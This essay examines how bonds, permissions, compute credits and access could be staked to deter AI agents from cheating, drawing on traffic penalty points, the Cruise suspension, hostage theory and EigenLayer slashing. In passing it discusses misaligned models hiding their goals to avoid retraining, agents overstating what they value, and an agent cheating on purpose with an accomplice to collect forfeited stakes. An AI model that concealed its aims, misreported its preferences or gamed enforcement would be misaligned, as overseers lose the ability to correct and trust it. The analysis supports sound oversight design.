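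Spain is a cleaner test because it introduced penalty points in July 2006 without changing its fines. Drivers started with 12 points and lost two to six per offence. *Penalty-Point System, Deterrence and Road Safety* (Rebollo-Sanz, Rodríguez-López and Rodríguez-Planas, 2018) compares records of crashes outside towns from the two years before and after the change. The number of drivers in these crashes who had committed an offence now penalised with points fell by 13.8%. The fall was 29.5% for the most severe offences and 11.7% for mild ones. Deaths in crashes involving any of these offences fell by 16.1%.

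Incidents for which drivers didn't lose points, such as sudden breakdowns, showed no change. Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues also rule out that the improvement came from taking bad drivers off the road, so deterrence seems to explain most of it. The government had advertised the new system heavily for six months, which may explain some of the effect.

The studies show that people respond to the threat of losing a permission when they know the rules and can see how close they are to the limit, but neither shows that a permission is a better stake than money. Spain added points to its existing fines, and nobody knows what larger fines would have done. In Quebec, only 1.4% of drivers had more than seven points, and Pinquet and colleagues conclude that fines were the more effective incentive on average.

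### California suspends Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless cars. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the taxi pulled over. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. The company could still test cars with a safety driver.

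Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless service across the United States. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. GM planned to spend about $1 billion less on Cruise in 2024. By comparison, Cruise later agreed to pay state and federal authorities about $2.1 million in fines and penalties. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. The accident and the dispute over the video would have damaged Cruise even if it had kept its permit, but losing permission to operate almost certainly cost it far more than the fines did.

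The suspension could not have deterred the driving software, which had no goal that involved keeping a permit. The software pulled over because its developers had programmed it to do so after some collisions, and it had misclassified this one. The suspension only incapacitated the software. Cruise fixed the fault by recalling 950 cars and changing the program.

Only the company and its staff could respond to the threat of suspension. It gave Cruise a strong reason to avoid accidents, but also a reason to play down any that happened. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its response to the accident blamed poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the accident. Whatever the motive, its handling of the evidence gave regulators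 a second ground for suspension, in addition to safety.

Unlike Cruise's software, an agent built on a language model can take into account what its operator tells it about the permission and what would end it when it chooses what to do. The missing bond experiment would have to test whether it would do so.

### Partial, late and unbelievable suspensions

An all-or-nothing permission is a clumsy stake because the penalty is the same for a $300 theft as for a $30,000 theft. Authorities can instead vary how long the permission is lost. In Quebec, a driver who reaches the limit loses the licence for three, six or 12 months, according to the licensing agency SAAQ. Authorities can also reduce what the permission covers, as Baxi does. California's DMV tried this with Cruise two months before the suspension, asking it to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to run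 no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

Delay is a bigger problem. According to ONISR (2022), the French road safety observatory, drivers in France lose their points several months after the offence because the authorities wait for the driver to pay the fine, exhaust the appeals or receive a court judgment. That may be tolerable for a driver who offends occasionally, but an agent can do many more jobs before it is stopped. If revocation takes effect five jobs after the evaluator first catches the indifferent currency agent, the expected number of thefts rises from four to nine, and clients lose about $2,700 instead of $1,200. An agent that does five jobs a minute could cause that loss in under two minutes.

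Freezing an agent's permissions quickly and temporarily, then deciding more slowly whether to revoke them, would limit the damage. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a blockchain-based economy of agents in which software halts suspicious work without waiting for a person. Human owners set the threshold for a freeze, and agents can't change it. A low threshold will stop many honest agents, so the freeze has to be short and shouldn't count as a finding of misconduct.

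Sometimes the authority doesn't want to carry out the threat. Suppose the currency agent cheats on only one job in ten. Its clients lose an average of $30 a day to theft, but its work is still worth $40 a day more to them than the next-best service. Even after the evaluator catches the agent, the clients are better off letting it continue. An agent that foresees this has little reason to fear suspension.

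The stake then has to be larger, as it does with a provider that carries out only some suspensions. If the authority suspends the agent after only half of the findings against it, the loss needed to deter a $300 theft doubles to $2,400, or 24 days of suspension. But clients also lose more from a longer suspension, which makes the authority less willing to impose it, so the threat may become even less believable.

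The same difficulty has arisen in traffic law. Pinquet and colleagues mention that after Quebec tied premiums to points, police officers might have become more hesitant to issue points and given warnings instead. The Connexion reported that the French Senate backed a proposal to let drivers recover a single point after six months instead of a year. One senator argued that this would keep people from losing their jobs over minor speeding offences.

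A client can make the threat of suspension more believable by keeping a replacement ready. If the next-best service is only $5 a day worse, the clients in the example gain $25 a day from suspending the agent. California was in a similar position with Cruise, because San Francisco still had human drivers and Waymo, a rival driverless service. A regulator would find it much harder to suspend the only agent that runs a hospital's pharmacy. Demotion helps in such cases too, because the agent can keep doing the work that clients need most while it loses the permission it abused.

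The loss may also fall on people who did nothing wrong. Ruan and Zhang deliberately pass sanctions on to the agent's human owner, expecting owners to then make their agents behave. This makes sense when the owner controls the agent's training or instructions, but it is less fair to a small business that rents an agent and can change neither.

In Baxi's scheme, an agent that delegates a task is liable for its sub-agent's violations, and the whole chain can take only work that its lowest-ranked member is certified to do. If a tier 3 agent builds a service around another tier 3 agent, and an audit demotes that sub-agent to tier 1, the service can take only tier 1 work until the first agent finds a replacement. These rules give agents a reason to choose their partners carefully, but one demotion can interrupt the work of many clients who have never heard of the sub-agent.

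## Who chooses the stake, who holds it and who gains from forfeiture

A client that can keep a forfeited $1,200 cash bond has a financial incentive to find fault with honest work. A marketplace gains no money by suspending an agent, so it lacks that incentive. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson analysed stakes that companies give one another to support a deal, which he called hostages. How well a hostage supports the deal depends heavily on whether the company holding it would like to keep it.

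### A stake nobody else wants

Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) presents the fuller model, in which a supplier can fill an order cheaply only by first buying equipment it can't use for anything else. If the buyer cancels, the supplier loses what it spent on the equipment. Suppose the equipment costs $100 and filling the order costs another $300. By the delivery date, the goods may be worth anything from nothing to $1,000 to the buyer, with every value equally likely.

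Without a hostage, Williamson's formulas give a break-even price of $500. The buyer cancels whenever the goods turn out to be worth less than that, even if they are worth more than the $300 they cost to make. If the buyer posts $100 in cash as a hostage, which the supplier keeps after a cancellation, the price falls to $400. The buyer now accepts any goods worth more than $300, because cancelling costs it $100. Its average gain rises from $125 to $145.

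If the hostage costs the buyer $100 but is worthless to the supplier, the price is about $455 and the buyer's average gain is only $108, which is less than with no hostage. More than a third of orders end in cancellation, and each cancellation destroys $100 of value.

Money seems to be the ideal hostage as long as the supplier behaves well. But a supplier that holds cash can provoke a cancellation by withholding information or doing only the minimum the contract requires. It can also claim to have bought equipment it never bought, or use gaps in the contract to demand better terms.

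Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* shows how a deposit can tempt whoever holds it to break the deal, and why having the other side leave the deposit instead doesn't solve this. A buyer who has agreed to pay $1,000 for rice next month could leave a deposit, but the seller might keep it and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller leaves a deposit instead, the buyer might refuse the rice and keep the money. The buyer's eldest son would be a better stake, because the seller gains nothing by keeping him.

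The holder's temptation can be written much like the deterrence condition. Let S be what the stake is worth to the agent, α the fraction of that value the client could get out of it, r the chance that a false accusation succeeds, and c the cost of making one. A false accusation pays if

r × α × S > c

Suppose a client lies to claim an agent's cash stake of $1,200. If lying costs $50 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, the client gains $70 on average. The client would lose money on average if the stake were worth less than $500 to the client. Doubling a cash stake to deter the agent also doubles what the client can win by lying.

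Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally to offer the ugly one as a hostage, since the enemy is less likely to want to keep her. This advice is for cases where the hostage only has to show that the giver is reliable. Parisi (2017) generalizes the idea by defining a hostage as something valuable to the giver but worth little or nothing to the holder or to society, whereas both sides usually value collateral equally.

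By this test, the assets an agent could pledge rank roughly as follows, from best to worst.

| Stake | What the client could do with it | Who else might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Permission tied to one agent | Nothing | Rival agents that take over its work |
| Access to a service | Nothing | A provider that runs competing agents |
| Credits the agent can't transfer | Nothing | The provider, which keeps the prepaid money |
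| Private weights | Run or sell them, if it gets a copy | Competing developers |
| Cash | Spend it | Whoever holds it |
| Transferable chip-hours | Use or resell them | Whoever holds them |

When chips are plentiful, a client would rather have cash than chip-hours. In a shortage, a client with its own deadline might value 1,000 staked chip-hours at $6,000, even though their listed price is $2,500. A shortage therefore makes compute a stronger deterrent, but it also makes the client more tempted to steal the stake.

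Credits seem protected from the client, but the provider that freezes them has a conflict of interest. If it cancels $1,200 of prepaid credits, it keeps the money and no longer has to supply the compute. An agreement could remove this incentive by requiring the provider to hand over whatever it saves.

Someone can gain even from the loss of a permission. If a platform caps the number of trading permits and auctions them, it can sell a revoked permit again. A rival might also file false complaints to get an agent suspended and win its customers. The permission has to be hard to reassign, and the people who decide on complaints shouldn't compete with the agent.

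### Misjudging what the agent has to lose

A hostage that is worthless to the holder is safe from the holder, but the holder can easily overestimate its value to the giver. Friedman tells a story from the 12th-century war between King Stephen and Matilda over the English crown. John Marshall held Newbury Castle for Matilda. When Stephen attacked, John offered to surrender if no relieving army arrived within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage.

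John used the truce to bring in supplies and soldiers. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill John's son William, John answered that he still had another son and could father more. Stephen let William live, and William later became regent of England.

Friedman's explanation is that Stephen overestimated how much William was worth to his father. John replied, in effect, that he could easily replace him. But John may equally have loved his son and guessed that Stephen wouldn't kill him. In the deterrence condition, L was too small on the first reading, and p was too small on the second. A client whose agent ignores a threatened suspension has the same difficulty telling which explanation is right. A bigger stake helps only if the agent ignored the threat because it put too little value on the stake, not because it doubted the client would carry out the threat.

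Friedman finds the same mistake in a Norse myth. The wolf Fenrir let the gods tie him up only after the god Tyr put a hand in his mouth as a guarantee that they would free him. They broke the promise, and Tyr lost his hand, though all the gods benefited. An operator with 50 agents could similarly sacrifice one agent's permission to commit a fraud, if the fraud earned the operator more than that agent did.

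### Asking the agent

Asking an agent what it would hate to lose is not a reliable way to avoid Stephen's mistake, because an agent that plans to cheat should name whatever it values least and claim to value it highly. An agent that doesn't plan to cheat has a weaker incentive to do the same, since an evaluator may wrongly penalise it, so an exaggerated answer is not good evidence that the agent means to cheat.

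*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* suggests checking whether a model makes the same choices under very different prompts. Some prompts would imply that the person hopes the model will accept an offer, others would imply that the person hopes it will decline, and the prompts would vary in how much they explain. This would detect answers that merely follow the wording, but not a model that lies consistently, or one whose sincere preferences have no effect on its work, as in Zhou and Ackerman's essay competition.

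Experimental economists have a method in which a false answer can leave the agent worse off. The client asks for the lowest price at which the agent would give up a service for 12 days, then draws a price at random. If the random price is at least as high as the agent's answer, the client pays the random price and the agent loses the service for those 12 days. Otherwise, the agent keeps the service and receives no payment.

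Suppose the service is worth $400 to the agent. If the agent claims $1,200 and the random price is $800, it misses a trade that would have gained it $400. If it claims $100 and the price is $250, it must accept a trade that loses it $150. Telling the truth is therefore its best choice, as long as the answer affects nothing else. But if the agent knows that the client will use the answer to value a stake, it may choose to miss a few good trades to make the service look more valuable. The method also assumes that the agent wants money, although the prize could be compute instead.

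It may also be better not to ask a model what it wants, because a misaligned model that answers risks being retrained by its developer. If it says that it would hate to lose the 1,000 GPU-hours it needs for a project of its own, the developer learns that the project exists. Stating all the terms in money would let the model negotiate without revealing its goals, since almost any agent could have some use for $2,500.

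This privacy stops the client from telling which in-kind stake would deter the agent more than cash. Letting the agent choose privately from several stakes with the same market price doesn't help, because it will choose the one it minds losing least. A hired agent with an assigned task has little to hide, so the client may as well look at what the task requires. For a model that might be hiding its aims, it seems sensible to start by discussing the stake in money terms, even if the stake ends up being something else.

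### What happens to a forfeited stake

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, distinguishes three functions of a hostage. It can bind the giver, who would lose more by cheating than they would gain. It can compensate the victim. It can also signal that the giver doesn't expect to cheat, because someone who does is less willing to post it.

In Raub's example, an employer pays to train a new employee who might then leave for a better offer. An agreement to repay some of the training costs if they leave early binds the employee and compensates the employer. Buying a house near the office also binds the employee, because moving again would be expensive, and it signals that they don't expect an outside offer. But the employer gets nothing if the employee leaves anyway. Access and permissions are like the house, since they can bind and signal, but forfeiting them compensates nobody.

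For a stake that somebody else can use, the agreement has to say who gets it.

| After forfeiture | Deterrence | Compensation | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone destroys the stake | The agent loses all of it, but victims have less reason to report | None | No direct prize |
| The victim gets it | The agent loses all of it, and victims have a reason to report | Up to the value of the stake | A prize for anyone who can pose as a victim |
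| The holder keeps it | The agent loses all of it, unless it colludes with the holder | None | A prize for the party best placed to take the stake |

Where a forfeited stake goes affects deterrence because it changes the chance of forfeiture, even though the agent loses $1,200 in every case. If complaining costs a client $50 and the evaluator then burns the whole stake, a client that has lost $300 has no financial reason to complain. If the client gets its $300 back whenever it wins, it should complain as long as its chance of winning is better than one in six.

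Destroying a forfeited stake wastes more value with some assets than with others. When a blockchain program burns $1,200 in tokens, the remaining tokens should become slightly more valuable, so other holders gain roughly what the agent loses. But nobody gets the computing if a provider lets 480 forfeited chip-hours go unused.

EigenLayer, a system where people risk cryptocurrency to back online services, lets a service burn forfeited funds or pass them to someone else. EigenCloud's *Redistribution*, part of the system's documentation, recommends passing them on for uses such as lending and insurance, where a victim needs compensation, but warns that this creates an incentive to take users' funds. An attacker who steals the keys that control forfeiture can only destroy the funds if the service burns them, but can keep them all if the service redistributes them to an account the attacker also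 controls.

A forum post on EigenLayer, *Risks of an in-protocol redistribution design*, explains how much redistributing forfeited stakes, instead of burning them, adds to the reward for an attack. A service might look after $15,000 of clients' money and hold a $25,000 stake against misconduct. Someone who corrupts its managers can steal at most $15,000 if the service burns forfeited stakes, but up to $40,000 if it redistributes them. Burning gives no protection if the managers can instantly replace the burn address with their own. The post therefore suggests delaying such a change long enough for people to withdraw their money, though this works only if they notice the change.

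Under EigenCloud's stricter rule, a service must choose between burning and redistributing forfeited funds when it sets up a group of operators, and can never change that choice or the receiving account for that group. Forfeited funds cannot leave the system for seven days, and EigenCloud advises services to add a period in which someone can veto a mistaken forfeiture.

The same forum post describes how an operator that manages other people's stakes can steal them through forfeiture. The operator creates a sham service, pledges the stakes to it, finds itself guilty and collects the forfeited funds. An AI agent could do this with its owner's money by working for an accomplice and cheating on purpose. The $25,000 meant to deter the agent would then reward it. Pledging the agent's own trading permission avoids this, because the accomplice can't use it.

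When the stake is cash, a sensible compromise is to pay the victim its proven loss and burn the rest. In the currency example, the client would get $300 from the $1,200 stake, and the other $900 would be burned. The agent still risks the full amount, but a client that falsely claims a $300 loss can gain only $300. The evaluator has to check how much the client lost as well as whether the agent cheated, or clients will claim more than they lost.

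### When the enforcer profits

English landlords used to hold their tenants' deposits and decide how much to return. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 01 March 2004 vol 418 c775W* (2004), a record of the British Parliament, former tenants thought the landlord had unreasonably kept some or all of the deposit in 21% of completed tenancies with a deposit between 2000 and 2003, or about 105,000 tenancies a year. The survey didn't include landlords, some of whom no doubt had good reasons to keep the money.

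In 2007 the government brought in a law to protect tenants from landlords who unfairly withheld their deposits. Landlords must now protect deposits through a government-backed scheme, which also handles disputes, according to Oxford City Council's *Tenancy deposit protection*. A client holding an agent's cash bond is in much the same position as a landlord before 2007.

Public authorities also respond to financial incentives. American police can seize property they link to a crime, and a federal programme called equitable sharing gives local forces part of the proceeds. *Civil Asset Forfeiture Laws and Equitable Sharing Activity by the Police* compares nearly 600 forces between 2000 and 2012. Forces collected more from the federal programme in states whose own laws made forfeiture harder or less profitable for them. This suggests that police chose the more profitable option, though states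 differ in other ways. This summary of the paper comes from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against civil forfeiture.

Paying enforcers could still be worthwhile if it led them to catch more offenders. Alam and Rai (2025) tested this with human players in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*. One player received $20 and chose whether to keep it all or split it equally with a second. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first. In some rounds, the third player earned five cents for doing so. The first player knew about this bonus but not its size.

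Paid punishers penalised selfish players 72% of the time, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers. They also penalised players who had shared fairly more often, 23% of the time compared with 8%. Paying punishers therefore raised p − f, the gap between the two rates, from 0.43 to 0.49. Under the condition (p − f) × L ≥ G, this should have given players slightly more reason to share.

Sharing fell sharply when paid punishers were introduced but held steady with unpaid ones. The drop came in the first round, before the paid punishers had acted, so players weren't simply reacting to unfair penalties. In another experiment, Alam and Rai had the software punish every selfish choice and no fair ones. Sharing grew over eight rounds, but players who thought the punisher was paid continued to share less.

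Alam and Rai argue that paying punishers hides their motives, so people no longer see a penalty as a sign that they did something wrong. *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* reports a similar experimental result. AI agents may not react this way, but if they do, the deterrence condition overstates what a self-interested evaluator can achieve.

Players shared more when the game made it impossible to penalise fair players, and the increase was larger when punishers were paid than when they were unpaid. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a program that allows a stake to be forfeited only after independent evidence of a breach, such as a bank record that contradicts the agent's report.

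Clients may choose evaluators poorly. When Alam and Rai let the second players decide, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. The players were trying to maximise their earnings, but choosing a paid, severe punisher cut their payouts by about 20% compared with having none.

### Wrongful forfeiture and extortion

Raub notes that a simple model of hostages implies, implausibly, that a person who intends to be honest should be willing to post a hostage of any value, because they will always get it back. In practice, hostages are usually limited in value, and one good reason is that honest people can lose them.

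If an honest agent expects to earn $100 from a job and has a 5% chance of wrongly forfeiting its stake, it should refuse any stake it values at more than $2,000. That limit can be too low to deter cheating. If the evaluator catches one cheat in four, a $2,000 stake deters cheating only for gains of up to $400. To deter cheating for larger gains, the client has to pay a higher fee or find a more accurate evaluator.

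Insurance could spread the cost of wrongful forfeitures. The British government's *Bond Insurance Policy* covers exporters for up to 100% of their losses if a foreign buyer makes an unfair demand for payment under a bond. Similar cover for an agent with a $2,000 stake and a 5% risk of wrongful forfeiture would cost at least $100 a job. The insurer must refuse to pay when the agent cheated, or the stake no longer deters cheating. Cash insurance suits cash stakes better than stakes of access or compute, because a payout can't undo a deadline the agent missed after losing them.

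A holder that can't profit from keeping a stake may still profit from threatening to destroy it. Raub quotes Thomas Schelling's example of a kidnapper who wants to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that both have a secret to keep. This may get the prisoner released, but the kidnapper can then use the prisoner's secret for blackmail.

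Choosing a stake that is worthless to its holder prevents theft, but the holder can still extort money by threatening to take the stake away. For example, a platform that controls a trading permission worth $10,000 to an agent could demand $500 not to revoke it. The agent might refuse, expecting the platform to back down because revoking the permission would lose the platform, say, $2,000 in commission. But if the platform revokes one permission and 99 other agents then pay $500 each, it collects $49,500.

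Friedman suggests that King Stephen might have done better as the kind of person who carries out a threat even when doing so no longer serves a purpose. The same reputation would also make an extortionist more frightening, so a client needs a holder that always acts on a genuine finding of guilt and can't act without one. A blockchain program can come close to this for cash if nobody can alter the program and the evaluator is honest. With access or permissions, the provider still has to carry out the order, so the agreement should at least bar the provider from deciding guilt and end its power over the stake when the dispute period ends.

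### A stake of cash and access

A client might ask for both cash and access as collateral, because cash compensates the victim and nobody is tempted to steal the access. Suppose an agent could gain $20,000 by selling a client's confidential file, and the client would lose $15,000. If the agent forfeits its stake 80% of the times it cheats, deterring it requires a loss of $20,000 / 0.8, or $25,000.

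The agent posts $15,000 in cash and pledges access to a data service that it values at $10,000. It escapes forfeiture two times in ten when it cheats. If it has no substitute for the service, its expected loss from cheating is therefore $20,000, which is just enough to deter it. When misconduct is found, the cash covers the client's whole loss, but the client recovers only $12,000 per theft on average because some thefts go unpunished.

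Compared with a $25,000 cash stake, this reduces the most a dishonest client or evaluator can take to $15,000. It also frees $10,000 of the agent's money, which would earn about $200 over a three-month job if the agent could get 8% a year.

If the agent can replace the access for $2,000, forfeiture costs it only $17,000, and the expected loss drops to $13,600. Selling the file then leaves the agent $6,400 better off on average. The client would still get its $15,000 whenever the evaluator caught the agent, so it might not notice from its accounts that the stake no longer deterred the agent.

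Using an average value for the access doesn't solve the problem. If three agents in ten have the $2,000 substitute, the access is worth $7,600 to the average agent, and the client might ask for $17,400 in cash to make up the $25,000. An agent with the substitute would lose only $19,400, for an expected loss of $15,520, and would still cheat. The other seven would each have $27,400 at stake, more than is needed to deter them.

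A client that can't rule out a substitute should therefore value the access at $2,000 and ask for $23,000 in cash. The client should receive no more than its proven loss, up to $15,000, and the program should burn the other $8,000. The access replaces only $2,000 of cash, which saves the agent about $40 over three months. Arranging the pledge would probably cost more than that unless the provider already offers a way to pledge access.
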